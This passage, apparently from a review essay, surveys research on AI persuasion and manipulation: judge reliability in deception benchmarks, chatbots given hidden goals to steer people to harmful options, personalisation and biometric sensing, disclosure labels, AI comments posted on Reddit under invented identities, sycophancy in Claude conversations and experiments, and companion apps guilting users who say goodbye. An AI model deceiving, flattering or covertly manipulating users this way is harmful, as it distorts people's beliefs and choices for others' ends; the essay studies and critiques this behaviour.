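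The judge's verdicts matched those of university experts 94.8% of the time on clear cases. Its accuracy against human raters was only 57.3% on replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, many of which were borderline.

People did not agree with one another either. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, agreement between experts and the AI judge was 0.15 on a small sample of these harder replies. Agreement between experts and laypeople was -0.046. The cues themselves therefore seem to be part of the problem. For example, whether people think a warning about facial recognition exaggerates the danger depends on how dangerous they think facial recognition is.

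An unreliable judge can still be useful for comparisons. If it makes the same kinds of mistake in both conditions, the difference between 8.8% and 30.3% is probably real, even if both figures are somewhat off. Comparing figures from different judges is riskier. *ASSERT* had three models judge the same 120 GPT-5.5 conversations for deception. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 passed 80% of them, GPT-5.5 passed 82% and Grok 4.3 passed 95%. Opus and GPT-5.5 disagreed about 26 of the conversations despite their similar pass rates.

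The choice of judge could change which model looked more honest. When GPT-5.5 was the judge, 82% of GPT-5.5's conversations passed and 64% of Opus's did. When Opus was the judge, 80% of GPT-5.5's conversations passed and 97% of Opus's did.

A more detailed rubric also gives a judge more chances to fail an honest conversation by mistake. *ASSERT* has ten criteria, and a conversation fails if it fails any that apply to it. Suppose a judge wrongly fails honest conversations 2% of the time on each criterion, and the mistakes are independent. If all ten criteria apply, about 18% of honest conversations will fail. Splitting one criterion into three would make the model look worse even if its behaviour stayed the same.

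*ASSERT* does have an advantage over the list of eight cues because one of its criteria is misleading omission. For example, an assistant fails if it says that a plan is approved when, according to the documents, approval depends on a safety review. An omission counts only if it creates a false impression about something that matters to the user. Version B would probably fail this criterion.

*ASSERT* ignores intention, but Yue and colleagues tried to assess it. They had each model write down its reasoning before every reply, and the judge read both. This can expose a plan that the reply conceals, but the written reasoning may not be what produced the reply. A score that depends on this reasoning may also reward models that leave their plans out of it. For a test that outsiders can repeat, it seems better to score what the user saw and treat the reasoning as separate evidence.

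### A hidden goal without a list of tactics

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared three versions of GPT-4o in an experiment with 233 people. One was a neutral adviser. Another had the goal of covertly steering people towards a particular harmful option. The third had the same goal and a list of psychological tactics, such as charm, guilt trips and false urgency. All three had information about each person's personality.

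Each scenario offered one good option and three bad ones. In a question about fitness trackers, for example, the bad options were a product that did not exist, one that was over budget, and one whose subscription fees would eventually put it over budget. Other scenarios concerned emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. People rated the options before and after a conversation of at least ten turns.

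People switched to a harmful option much more often when the adviser had a hidden goal, but adding the list of tactics made almost no difference. In the financial scenarios, they switched in 28.3% of cases with the neutral adviser (the paper's abstract gives 35.8%), 61.4% with the hidden goal alone and 59.6% with the goal and the tactics. In the emotional scenarios, the figures were 12.8%, 42.3% and 41.5%.

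This fits the Gemini results, but it does not show that tactics are unimportant. The agent without the list could still come up with its own tactics. It was instructed to consider each person's vulnerabilities and choose a strategy, and GPT-4o's training data presumably included a good deal about guilt trips. With 233 people spread over six groups, the experiment could also have missed a modest difference. It does show that an examiner cannot clear a company just because its prompt mentions no manipulative tactics.

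The agent with the list tended to use pleasant tactics. In the emotional scenarios, it used what the researchers call pleasure induction in 45.8% of its replies and guilt trips in 5.1%. Pleasure induction and charm are not among the eight cues that Akbulut and colleagues counted, so their judge might have given this agent quite a good score.

The neutral adviser also changed people's minds. In the financial scenarios, they switched to the best option in 31.7% of cases after talking to it, compared with about 5% for the other two agents. A test that measured only how often people changed their minds would count this against the adviser. Sabour and colleagues avoided this mistake by deciding in advance which option was best. That is reasonable when one of the products does not exist, but less neutral when the question is how to deal with a friend.

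### Measuring both

Neither kind of result can replace the other. A low cue count does not show that a chatbot left people free to judge for themselves, because it may have misled them by being selective about what it told them, as in version B. People who start out badly informed ought to change their beliefs a lot, so a large shift in belief does not by itself show manipulation. The harm threshold in the EU's AI Act raises a similar difficulty, because someone has to decide which outcomes are harmful.

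Tarsney's standard offers a way to do that without choosing the right answer in advance, but none of these experiments measured what people would endorse if well informed. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, came closer to measuring this. They had 2,012 people choose an e-book, in most cases with a chatbot's help, and then offered them a dollar instead. After revealing which books were sponsored, they repeated the offer. Where the chatbot had actively promoted sponsored books, the share of people who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points.

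Between 30% and 39% had kept their book the first time, so roughly one in seven changed their minds. This was a real choice with a little money at stake, which makes it better evidence than a questionnaire. But people learned only that some books were sponsored, and nothing about the books they had missed. They also could not exchange their book for another, so someone might keep a mediocre novel because they valued it at more than a dollar, even though they would have preferred a different one.

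The Gemini experiments could have measured informed endorsement with little extra work. The funds were fictitious, so the researchers had written every fact about them. Each person in the control group read six cards that favoured one fund, while another six favoured the second. An extra group could have read all twelve with no time limit. Their average opinion would have been a reasonable benchmark, provided Gemini did not make up further facts about the funds.

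A study of both process and outcome would also have to vary the facts and the cues separately. Suppose everyone first gives the riskier fund 40 out of 100, and those who read all twelve cards settle on 55. Four other groups talk to chatbots that give either balanced or selected facts, with few cues or many. The results might look like this invented example.

| Facts | Cues | Rating after the chat | Gap from 55 |
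|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Few | 58 | 3 |
| Balanced | Many | 50 | 5 |
| Selected | Few | 75 | 20 |
| Selected | Many | 72 | 17 |

The chatbot that selected its facts used few cues, so it would pass a cue count, although its users ended up furthest from the informed view. Measuring how far people moved would make the honest chatbot in the first row (18 points) look worse than the one in the second row (10 points). Measuring the gap from the informed view of 55 avoids both mistakes. But the second chatbot would also pass this test, because it brought people closer to the informed view, even though it frightened them or made them feel guilty.

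The theories disagree about that second chatbot, and no experiment could settle it. The chatbot did nothing wrong on Tarsney's test, but on a reasons-based account its users can complain about how it treated them, even if they are better off. I expect most people would side with the users if the chatbot had shamed them, and would care less if it had only hurried them a little.

The researchers could also give the chatbot users all twelve cards afterwards, as with the missing facts about the rent freeze, and see how much influence remained. Some might remain because first impressions last, so another group should read six one-sided cards first and the other six later. If the chatbot users were still influenced more than this group, the difference would probably be due to something about the conversation itself, such as pressure or misplaced trust.

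At least two different AI judges should score the transcripts without knowing how the users' opinions changed, and people should check the cases where the judges disagree. The study doesn't need a huge number of participants. If individual ratings typically lie about 25 points from the average, detecting a 5-point difference between two groups takes about 400 people in each, or 2,400 for the six groups described here. Akbulut and colleagues recruited more than four times as many. Researchers should also tell every group the same thing about who built the chatbot and why. The on-screen warnings that Smith and colleagues tested covered both tactics and incentives, so their results can't show which of the two made people harder to influence.

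## Do personalisation and concealment make influence manipulative

In version B, the chatbot built its case around Dana's fear of never affording a home, without telling her that it was doing so or who wanted the sale. Many people would say the tailoring or the secrecy makes this conversation manipulative. A test based on either would be convenient, because both are easier to check than the quality of an argument. But good advisers also tailor what they say, and people often stay persuaded after learning how someone persuaded them.

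### Three things called personalisation

Personalisation means fitting a message to what the sender knows or infers about the individual recipient. Researchers use the word for at least three practices.

A chatbot can respond to the reasons a person gives. If Dana says she will need her money in two years, a good adviser points out that two years may be too short to recover from a loss. A chatbot can also match a message to someone's group or personality, such as by writing one appeal for young left-wing readers and another for older religious ones. Advertisers did this long before AI. *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising* notes that motorcycle magazines carry few advertisements for cosmetics. Finally, a chatbot can target a weakness that makes the person judge badly, such as panic or exhaustion. The same paper argues that tailoring comes closest to manipulation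 when companies aim at anxieties they have inferred.

The data a chatbot uses do not show which of these it is doing. Dana herself mentioned her fear about housing. An adviser who treated that fear as a reason would have asked when she hoped to buy and how much of her deposit she could afford to lose. The chatbot in version B used it to decide which facts to leave out. A ban on inferring sensitive traits would not have protected her, because the chatbot did not have to infer her fear.

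The theories give different verdicts on the three practices.

| Theory | Answering her reasons | Matching her group or personality | Targeting a weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Allowed if she endorses the result | Allowed if she endorses the result | Allowed if she endorses the result |
| Tarsney | Allowed unless it takes her further from her informed view | Same | Same |
| Christman | Allowed | Allowed if she would keep her view on learning of it | Usually not allowed |
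| Mele | Allowed | Allowed if she can still question it | Not allowed if it bypasses her judgement |
| Relational accounts | Allowed | Suspect if the company knows far more about her than she knows about it | Not allowed if it exploits her dependence |
| Klenk | Allowed if meant to show her reasons | Allowed if meant to show her reasons | Not allowed |

Frankfurt's and Tarsney's rows hardly vary because both theories depend on where Dana ends up. A chatbot that timed its health warnings for when a smoker felt most frightened could pass Tarsney's test if the smoker would, on informed reflection, want to quit. Christman and Mele would both want to know how the fear affected the smoker's thinking.

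Klenk's view is the strictest about matching messages to people. It allows a teacher to explain probability to a football fan with penalty kicks, because the teacher chose the example to help the fan understand. But if a company uses cheerful wording with outgoing customers only because they then buy more, the wording is manipulative on Klenk's view, even if every customer gets the same facts. Christman would probably be more lenient, since few people would give up a sound opinion on learning that someone had used cheerful wording to argue for it.

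### How much does tailoring add?

Early results conflicted. Matz and colleagues (2024) ran four studies with 1,788 people, on subjects such as exercise and charitable giving. According to Dalmiere and colleagues' summary, messages personalised by ChatGPT were significantly more influential than non-personalised messages. The same year, *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* reported no advantage for political messages that GPT-4 had tailored to people's attributes. Hackenburg and Margetts, who wrote that paper, later agreed with critics in their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* that testing one model and one style of prompt could not show that personalisation never works.

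The most widely quoted figure comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which 900 people debated a topic such as school uniforms for about ten minutes against either another participant or GPT-4. Half of the opponents received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds of a participant agreeing more with their opponent afterwards were 81.2% higher than in the baseline condition.

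The baseline was a human opponent without the information, so the comparison changes both the type of opponent and its access to personal data. GPT-4 without personal data had odds 21.9% higher than that baseline, although chance could explain the difference. Comparing the two versions of GPT-4 isolates the effect of the data, and dividing 1.812 by 1.219 gives odds about 49% higher with it. The paper originally reported this difference as significant. But Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, found a calculation error and gave a gain of 48.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from -2.9% to +127.6%. They say the comparison cannot establish that personalisation helped GPT-4. Human debaters with the same information did no better than those without it.

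Hackenburg and colleagues' study of political conversations was large enough to detect much smaller effects. They gave some models the person's initial rating and written explanation of it, and trained others on these and nine further items, such as age, party and trust in AI. On average, personalisation added 0.43 percentage points (pp) of persuasion, with a 95% interval from 0.22 to 0.64, and no single method added more than 1 pp. The average gain was about a twentieth of the average effect of a conversation, or what one or two extra factual claims would be expected to add.

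*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) measured donations. Each participant read six social media posts from cancer charities and could divide a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. Some posts were generic, and some were tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity. Others were falsely personalised, so that an older, religious, right-leaning man might see an appeal written for a young, non-religious, left-leaning woman. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts and people wrote the rest.

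In the first experiment, with 658 people, accurate personalisation did not raise donations above the generic level, but false personalisation reduced them. In the second, with 642 people, the average accurately personalised post received 13.7% of the bonus, while generic and falsely personalised posts received about the same, at 11.1% and 11.0%. In both experiments, readers rated GPT-4.5's accurately personalised posts no more persuasive than its generic ones, and rated its falsely personalised posts less persuasive.

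### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they compared personalised messages with different things. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) compared political advertisements that matched people's personality with ones that did not. A gap between the two could mean that matching helps or that mismatching hurts. The donation study also included generic posts, and found that matching helped in one experiment and mismatching hurt in the other. Dalmiere and colleagues had GPT-4 personalise all its political texts and found that these persuaded people no more than neutral text did. But the study included no unpersonalised persuasive texts from GPT-4, so the result provides little evidence about the effect of personalisation itself.

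Conversation also narrows the gap between chatbots that have a profile of the user and those that don't, because either can learn a person's reasons from what they type. Hackenburg and colleagues found that talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message from it. Longer exchanges contain more arguments, so this difference does not measure personalisation. But a model that is already answering someone's objections may gain little from knowing their age. Readers of a charity's post get no such answers, so a good guess about who they are could matter more.

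Demographic data may also be a poor guide to what persuades an individual. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may misjudge what particular groups believe, or that the same arguments for a policy work best for nearly everyone.

Salvi and colleagues had 150 debates in each of their four main conditions, enough to detect only large differences. If ratings typically lie 25 points from the average, detecting a difference of 0.43 percentage points would take more than 50,000 people in each group, although adjusting for people's starting opinions reduces the number. Pooling smaller experiments does not yet help much, because *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) included seven studies, only one of which explicitly used personalisation.

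Small effects can still matter to a campaign. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, a 2024 paper on personality-matched advertisements, calls the effects it found "rather small" but estimates that replacing a typical mismatch with a perfect match would persuade about 2,500 more people in every 100,000. The estimate relies on how persuasive people said the advertisements were, so the number of changed votes would probably be lower.

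The averages suggest that banning profiles would do little to reduce the overall influence of political chatbots, but none of this evidence settles whether matching messages to profiles is manipulative.

### Reading a person's pulse

The large experiments mainly tested answering and matching, so their small average effects do not show that targeting a weakness is harmless. An average over everyone could also hide the effect of a tactic that works only on frightened or lonely people. The experiment by Sabour and colleagues cannot show what personal data added, because even their neutral adviser had it.

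Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing this in *Sensed but Not Told*. Their 24 participants wore a virtual reality headset and argued with a chatbot that took the opposite side on everyday issues. In some conversations, the headset secretly sent the chatbot their heart rate and pupil size after each turn, with an instruction to infer their state and adapt its tone. Before participants knew about the sensing, they rated the chatbot 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness when it had the signals and 2.33 when it did not. Across the whole study, participants' opinions moved towards the chatbot's in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of 46 without.

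Halfway through each session, the experimenters told participants about the sensing. The chatbot's advantage in the ratings then shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33, but the sensing's effect on opinions showed no reliable change. Because disclosure always came at this point, tiredness or practice could explain the lower ratings.

The study is very small, and a fast pulse can mean excitement as easily as fear. When the chatbot had no access to the signals, it also had no instruction to adapt, so its confident manner may have mattered more than any insight into people's emotions. With sensing, 68% of its replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% without. Even so, this kind of personalisation is hard to defend as responding to someone's reasons, because a pulse is not a reason for or against anything.

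### Labels and warnings

A company can hide that a machine wrote a message, that the message is meant to persuade, that it is tailored to the reader, or who benefits from it. Revealing one of these leaves the others hidden. If Susser and colleagues are right that manipulation is hidden influence, disclosure should give people back some control and make at least some messages lose their effect.

Telling people that AI wrote a message seems to do little to make it less persuasive. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o about one of four policies, such as paying college athletes. They told some people that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. Support rose by 9.74 percentage points (pp)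 on average, and the labels made no significant difference. People who saw the AI label moved 1.04 pp less than those who saw the human one, with an interval from 2.89 pp less to 0.80 pp more, so the AI label may still make messages modestly less persuasive.

Other studies have found that labelling a message lowers people's opinion of it. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when the label named an AI as the author. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) reports that people often overlooked personalised advertisements inside chatbot answers when they were unlabelled and trusted them less when they were labelled. These studies measured what people thought of a message, whereas Gallegos and colleagues measured whether it changed their view of the policy. Wei and colleagues' results suggest that people can think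 less of a persuader and still be persuaded, since participants' ratings fell after disclosure but the effect of sensing on their opinions did not reliably change.

Warnings about tailoring have also done little to reduce its effect. Carrella and colleagues chose people who scored especially high or low on openness to experience, a personality trait, and showed them real political advertisements from Facebook. Before some of the advertisements that matched a participant's personality, a pop-up warned that the text seemed tailored to appeal to them. In three experiments with 1,767 people in total, matched advertisements scored 0.15 to 0.22 points higher for persuasiveness on a five-point scale than unmatched ones. The pop-up reduced this advantage by only 0.03 to 0.06 points. The researchers suggest that some people may have read the warning as confirmation that the advertisement suited them.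 Participants also knew that the personality data came from surveys they had filled in themselves, which may have made the targeting seem less intrusive.

Warnings also failed in the study of biased writing assistants, but tolerance of tailoring is a less likely explanation there. Participants wrote about issues such as the death penalty while an AI system suggested sentence completions that favoured one side. Scientific American reports that most did not notice the bias or the change in their own views. Even people who used none of the suggested text changed their views. The suggestions had more effect when they appeared as people wrote than when people read them as ordinary text, according to *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. An earlier version, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, reports that the information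 in the suggestions does not fully explain the change.

The wording of these warnings probably matters. The researchers modelled theirs on the brief notices in real products, such as ChatGPT's reminder that it can make mistakes, according to a passage quoted in Unsung's *Their attitudes about the issues still shifted*. Such a notice does not show which way the system leans. The on-screen warnings that did work for Smith and colleagues described the chatbot's tactics and hidden incentives. People can probably use a warning better when it identifies something to discount, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

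### Not bothering to argue

Disclosure can even make people easier to persuade. In *From People to Prompts*, Tomaino (2026) describes experiments, run with colleagues, in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Half believed they were talking to a chatbot and half to another participant, but a language model wrote every reply. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were more persuaded.

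Tomaino attributes this to a belief that arguing with an AI is pointless. In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than humans, and many said it had no real opinions or that its position was fixed. People who think they can't persuade an AI have less reason to defend their own views.

In the debates that Salvi and colleagues ran, participants who believed their opponent was an AI similarly had 37.4% higher odds of agreeing more with it afterwards. That was only a correlation, and some people may have concluded that their opponent was an AI because its arguments were so good. Tomaino's experiments support the explanation that the belief caused the agreement, because the researchers decided what people believed. The effect may also be limited to conversations. Participants in Gallegos and colleagues' study read a fixed message, so they had nobody to argue with, regardless of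 how it was labelled.

It is unclear whether the people who argued less were reasoning worse. People often argue to avoid losing, and someone who stops doing that may listen more fairly but may also let weak points pass. Researchers could test this by having the chatbot make one good argument and one bad one. If people who know they are talking to an AI become more receptive to both, the label has made them less careful, but if they become more receptive only to the good one, it has probably made them less defensive.

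### The Reddit experiment

Over several months in 2024 and 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI systems to post more than 1,700 comments on Reddit's r/changemyview, a forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. Users did not know that they were arguing with AI or taking part in research until the forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. The AI systems sometimes used false identities, including those of a rape survivor and a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some replies, another model first guessed the user's age, gender, politics and other traits from their past posts. After a public outcry, the researchers decided not to publish their results.

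A draft of the results reported that the AI comments changed people's minds several times as often as human comments usually did, and that tailored comments did only slightly better than generic ones. Because there is no full published paper, these figures are weaker evidence than those from the other experiments, but the small gain from tailoring fits what Hackenburg and colleagues found.

The false identities are much harder to defend than the concealed intention to persuade, which was not the problem because the users had asked for persuasion. When someone who claims to have survived a crime describes its effects, readers reasonably treat the account as evidence. If a language model invented the account, it gives them a false reason, and the comment fails any test that requires honest reasons. A comment that makes a sound argument without an invented identity is a less clear case. The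 argument may not have manipulated its readers, who might keep their new opinion after learning the truth, as Christman would require. But the deception about the research still wronged them, and they might object strongly to having been experimented on without consent.

### When the effect survives disclosure

As with the disclosure test, people who stay persuaded may have accepted the reasons or may be unable to undo the influence. Gallegos and colleagues' results fit the first explanation quite well, because the researchers had corrected the factual errors in their messages and an author's name is no reason to reject a sound argument. The second explanation seems more likely for the writing assistants, because people's views shifted without their noticing and information explains only part of the effect.

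An experiment could separate the two by asking people to set the message aside. Researchers would write two messages in favour of a fictitious fund, one that gives a good reason, such as low fees, and one that gives no relevant reason but is tailored to the reader's anxieties. Each person would read one message. The researchers would then explain exactly how and why they wrote it, and check that the person understood. They would ask half of the readers for their own opinion of the fund. They would ask the other half what rating they would have given without the message, and pay them a bonus for coming close to the average rating from similar people who never saw it.

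Suppose that people who never saw either message rate the fund 50 out of 100. The other ratings might look like this invented example.

| Message | Own opinion after disclosure | Rating with the message set aside |
|---|---|---|
| Good reason | 57 | 51 |
| Tailored to anxieties | 55 | 54 |

Readers of the good reason are still 7 points above the people who saw nothing, but they can remove 6 of those points when asked, so they seem to hold the opinion because they accept the reason. Readers of the tailored message know what happened and have a financial reason to correct for it, but they can remove only 1 of their 5 points, so knowing has not given them back control. The researchers could not conclude this if the two rows looked alike, because people may find it hard to ignore anything they have just read.

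If ratings vary as much as before, the experiment would need about 800 people in each of its five groups to compare a drop of 6 points with a drop of 1. The researchers should also ask the "own opinion" groups whether they want to keep the influence. In Frankfurt's view, someone who cannot get rid of an opinion but is glad to have it would still be autonomous. Christman would worry more about someone who rejects the opinion but finds that it persists.

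## Whose approval counts when users like what misleads them

People sometimes like advice that misleads them, and some later change their minds. Anyone who tests a chatbot by asking for approval therefore has to decide whose approval counts. They could ask the user at the time or some months later, consider what the user would say with better information, or ask an outsider who looks at the relationship between the user and the chatbot. In version C, Dana is delighted on the day she buys the fund. But she may regret it by next year, she might have refused it if she had seen its full record, and her sister may have distrusted the friendship from the start.

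The choice of whose approval counts also matters in training, where rewarding a chatbot for approval can reinforce any behavior that wins it. One result may be sycophancy, researchers' term for a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter users without good reason.

### A week of conversations with Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had language models rate the conversations and summarise groups of similar ones.

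They call people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions don't fit those values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot could wrongly tell this person that the land is only scrub. It could pressure them into putting economic needs first when they care more about the forest. Or it could draft a public comment that doesn't express their view, which they send because they are short of time.

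A transcript rarely shows what someone values or what they did afterwards, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured whether a conversation could have had one of these effects. They compare this to the position of a doctor, who controls a patient's treatment and much of what the patient knows about their own health. That control creates a potential for disempowerment even if the doctor never misuses it.

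Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer, but each still appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. At least moderate potential for some kind of distortion appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

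In the conversations that could distort users' beliefs, Claude seldom invented facts and more often agreed too readily. For example, it wrote "CONFIRMED" to users who believed someone was organising a campaign against them. Many users asked for this kind of confirmation and then built further beliefs on it.

### Approval and regret

Sharma and colleagues also examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a larger share of thumbs up than average, whether the distortion concerned beliefs, value judgements or actions. This result does not show that people liked the distortion. Someone who wants a break-up message may simply be pleased to get a well-written one, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a less directive reply.

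High ratings also do not automatically carry over into training. Developers often train chatbots with a preference model, which predicts which replies people will like. Sharma and colleagues used one to choose from up to 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. It picked disempowering replies about as often as a random choice would have, so it did not favour them but did little to discourage them.

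The raters found signs that users' beliefs had actually become distorted in 0.048% of the week's conversations, and signs that users had acted against their values in 0.018%. Some users had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, and came back to say "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". Most users who had adopted false beliefs expressed no such regret and kept believing them. In the rated conversations, approval was above average when users had come to believe something false, and well below average when they had acted against their values.

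The low approval for actions is partly a product of the method. Regret was one of the main signs raters used to identify such actions, and people who regret following advice tend to rate it badly. The high approval for false beliefs has no such explanation and is more worrying. People can regret a message as soon as they send it, but they can't regret a belief as false until they stop holding it, so looking for regret will always miss those who are still misled.

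### Authenticity as the raters measured it

The definition draws on several theories of autonomy, and its treatment of values is closest to reflective endorsement. Sharma and colleagues think people must discover their values for themselves, and by values they mean lasting principles, not passing preferences. But the definition also requires accurate beliefs. This requirement is separate from authenticity, since people can wholeheartedly endorse a delusion, and it sets a standard of truth, which Tarsney deliberately avoided.

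The definition concerns outcomes, not capacities, so Dana could keep every capacity on Mele's list and still count as disempowered in version B. Attachment to the chatbot, dependence on it, treating it as an authority and being in a vulnerable state count only as "amplifying factors", which may make harm more likely, so relationships matter here as causes of disempowerment and not as part of it.

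For value judgements and actions, the raters instead scored how much the user delegates. The scale for value judgements runs from occasionally asking the chatbot's opinion to systematically handing over moral decisions. A monk who asked for guidance on every decision might score as severe, although obedience is one of his deepest values. If a chatbot talked someone out of her values in a single conversation, her case might score as mild. Sharma and colleagues accept that deference need not be harmful, which is another reason to read their figures as measures of potential.

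Version B would be hard to detect this way, because a rater with only the transcript would not notice the missing year. In version C, the last conversation might show that she is attached to the chatbot, but not how the attachment grew or whether she has stopped consulting her sister. A single transcript also cannot show whether she would have bought the fund anyway.

Users who regret following a chatbot's advice have little reason to tell it so, and Sharma and colleagues therefore think their figures for actual harm are probably too low. Mistakes by the raters could also make the figures too high. If the raters wrongly found misaligned actions in one ordinary conversation in 10,000, more than half of the 0.018% would be errors. The main rater's scores were within one level of a human's in over 95% of test cases, but that is a generous standard on a four-level scale.

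### Experiments on flattery

People choose what they discuss with Claude, so these conversations cannot show what flattery does to them. To test this, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, had 800 Americans discuss a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. On seven-point scales, those who used the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right and 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. The paper's 2025 preprint also reports that they rated its responses 9% higher for quality.

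Nobody knew who was in the right in these conflicts, so Cheng and colleagues ran two more experiments, in which 1,605 people imagined being the person Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute. A sycophantic reply again made people feel more justified and less willing to make amends, and the effects were larger. Whether people thought the reply came from an AI or a human made no significant difference, but the effects were stronger among those who considered the adviser objective.

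The non-sycophantic replies in the imagined disputes sided with the Reddit users, and the non-sycophantic chatbot in the real conflicts brought up the other person's perspective more often. The differences therefore combine the effect of flattery with the effect of being challenged. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) made a fairer comparison by using a neutral chatbot that presented several perspectives without taking a side. In an experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not lead people to blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with the neutral chatbot did. The two teams asked somewhat different questions, but part of the difference Cheng and colleagues found may reflect the benefit of hearing an objection.

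Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Those who used a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal matters. By the end, users of the sycophantic version were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask close friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with their real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among users of the neutral version, a small difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation. They did not spend less time with other people, and they found the conversations more helpful and felt better after them.

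When another 500 people briefly tried sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions without labels, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Their usual reasons were that it understood them best and was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

Ordinary chatbots already flatter people to some extent. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) repeatedly challenged GPT-5.4-mini's answers to factual questions. The model was accurate 59.6% of the time with no special instructions, 81.9% when told to put accuracy before agreement, and 8.7% when told to agree as much as possible. But when 200 people discussed policy with these versions and a mildly sycophantic one, they rated the most accurate version the least respectful and least satisfying.

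Users clearly approved less of the more accurate chatbot, but it is less clear that flattery harmed them. They changed their opinions about equally often with every version, and 198 people in a second experiment wrote equally good emails whichever version they used. With only about 50 people for each version, Naveed and Fain could have missed modest differences.

Users sometimes do not notice flattery. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a study of novices solving technical problems, most of the 24 participants could not tell a sycophantic chatbot from a less sycophantic one. They rated both highly for helpfulness and reliability.

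### Saying goodbye to a companion

A company may also treat the time people spend with a chatbot as a sign of approval. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, had GPT-4o play users who chatted briefly on companion apps and then said goodbye. Five popular apps responded to 37.4% of 1,000 farewells with what the researchers classed as emotional manipulation, such as "You're leaving already?" The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. A sixth app, the well-being app Flourish, did so in none of 200 farewells.

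De Freitas and colleagues then had 1,161 people talk to an AI companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye. After an ordinary farewell, people sent another 0.23 messages on average and stayed another 16 seconds. When the companion instead wrote that it wanted to say one more thing before they left, they sent another 3.60 messages and stayed another 98 seconds. The effect on the number of messages was very large, at 1.31 standard deviations. In a second experiment, with 1,160 people, the same line made people more curious but did not increase how much they expected to enjoy continuing. The researchers also read 250 conversations from the first experiment in which people had replied to a manipulative farewell. In about three quarters of them, the person repeated that they wanted to leave.

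So people may stay without approving. Stated disapproval is not a reliable guide either. Another 1,137 people read one of these farewells and imagined using the app. They rated the "one more thing" line more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but were no more likely to say they would stop using the app. Many more said they would stop when the companion pretended to grab the user's arm. The tactic that kept people longest was among the least likely to lose the company customers.

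A remark that makes the user curious at the end of a chat is fairly minor, and television series do much the same with cliffhangers. It is worse if the companion has nothing to say and makes the remark only because the user is leaving. The experiments also involved companions that people had just met, so the results cannot show how hard it would be for Dana to leave hers after months.

### Later and better-informed judges

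Frankfurt could reply that a thumbs up is not the kind of endorsement he meant. But the interview with Dana had the same weakness. People who still believe what a chatbot told them will go on approving of it, so immediate approval fails as a test.

Later regret is better evidence, because the person has had time to see the consequences. It is still hard to interpret, partly because it depends on how the fund happens to perform. People also change their minds without any pressure. In Yang's experiment, people told an assistant to cancel an investment, and 43% of those whose assistant simply complied later said they would rather suspend it. If the assistant had argued with them instead, the same change of mind might have looked like the result of manipulation.

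Users' regret can also be excessive. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who lost motivation and doubted their work after realising that ChatGPT's praise had been flattery. Some of that work may have been good. Under Christman's test, their reaction would count against the chatbot, but it would not show that their original confidence was mistaken.

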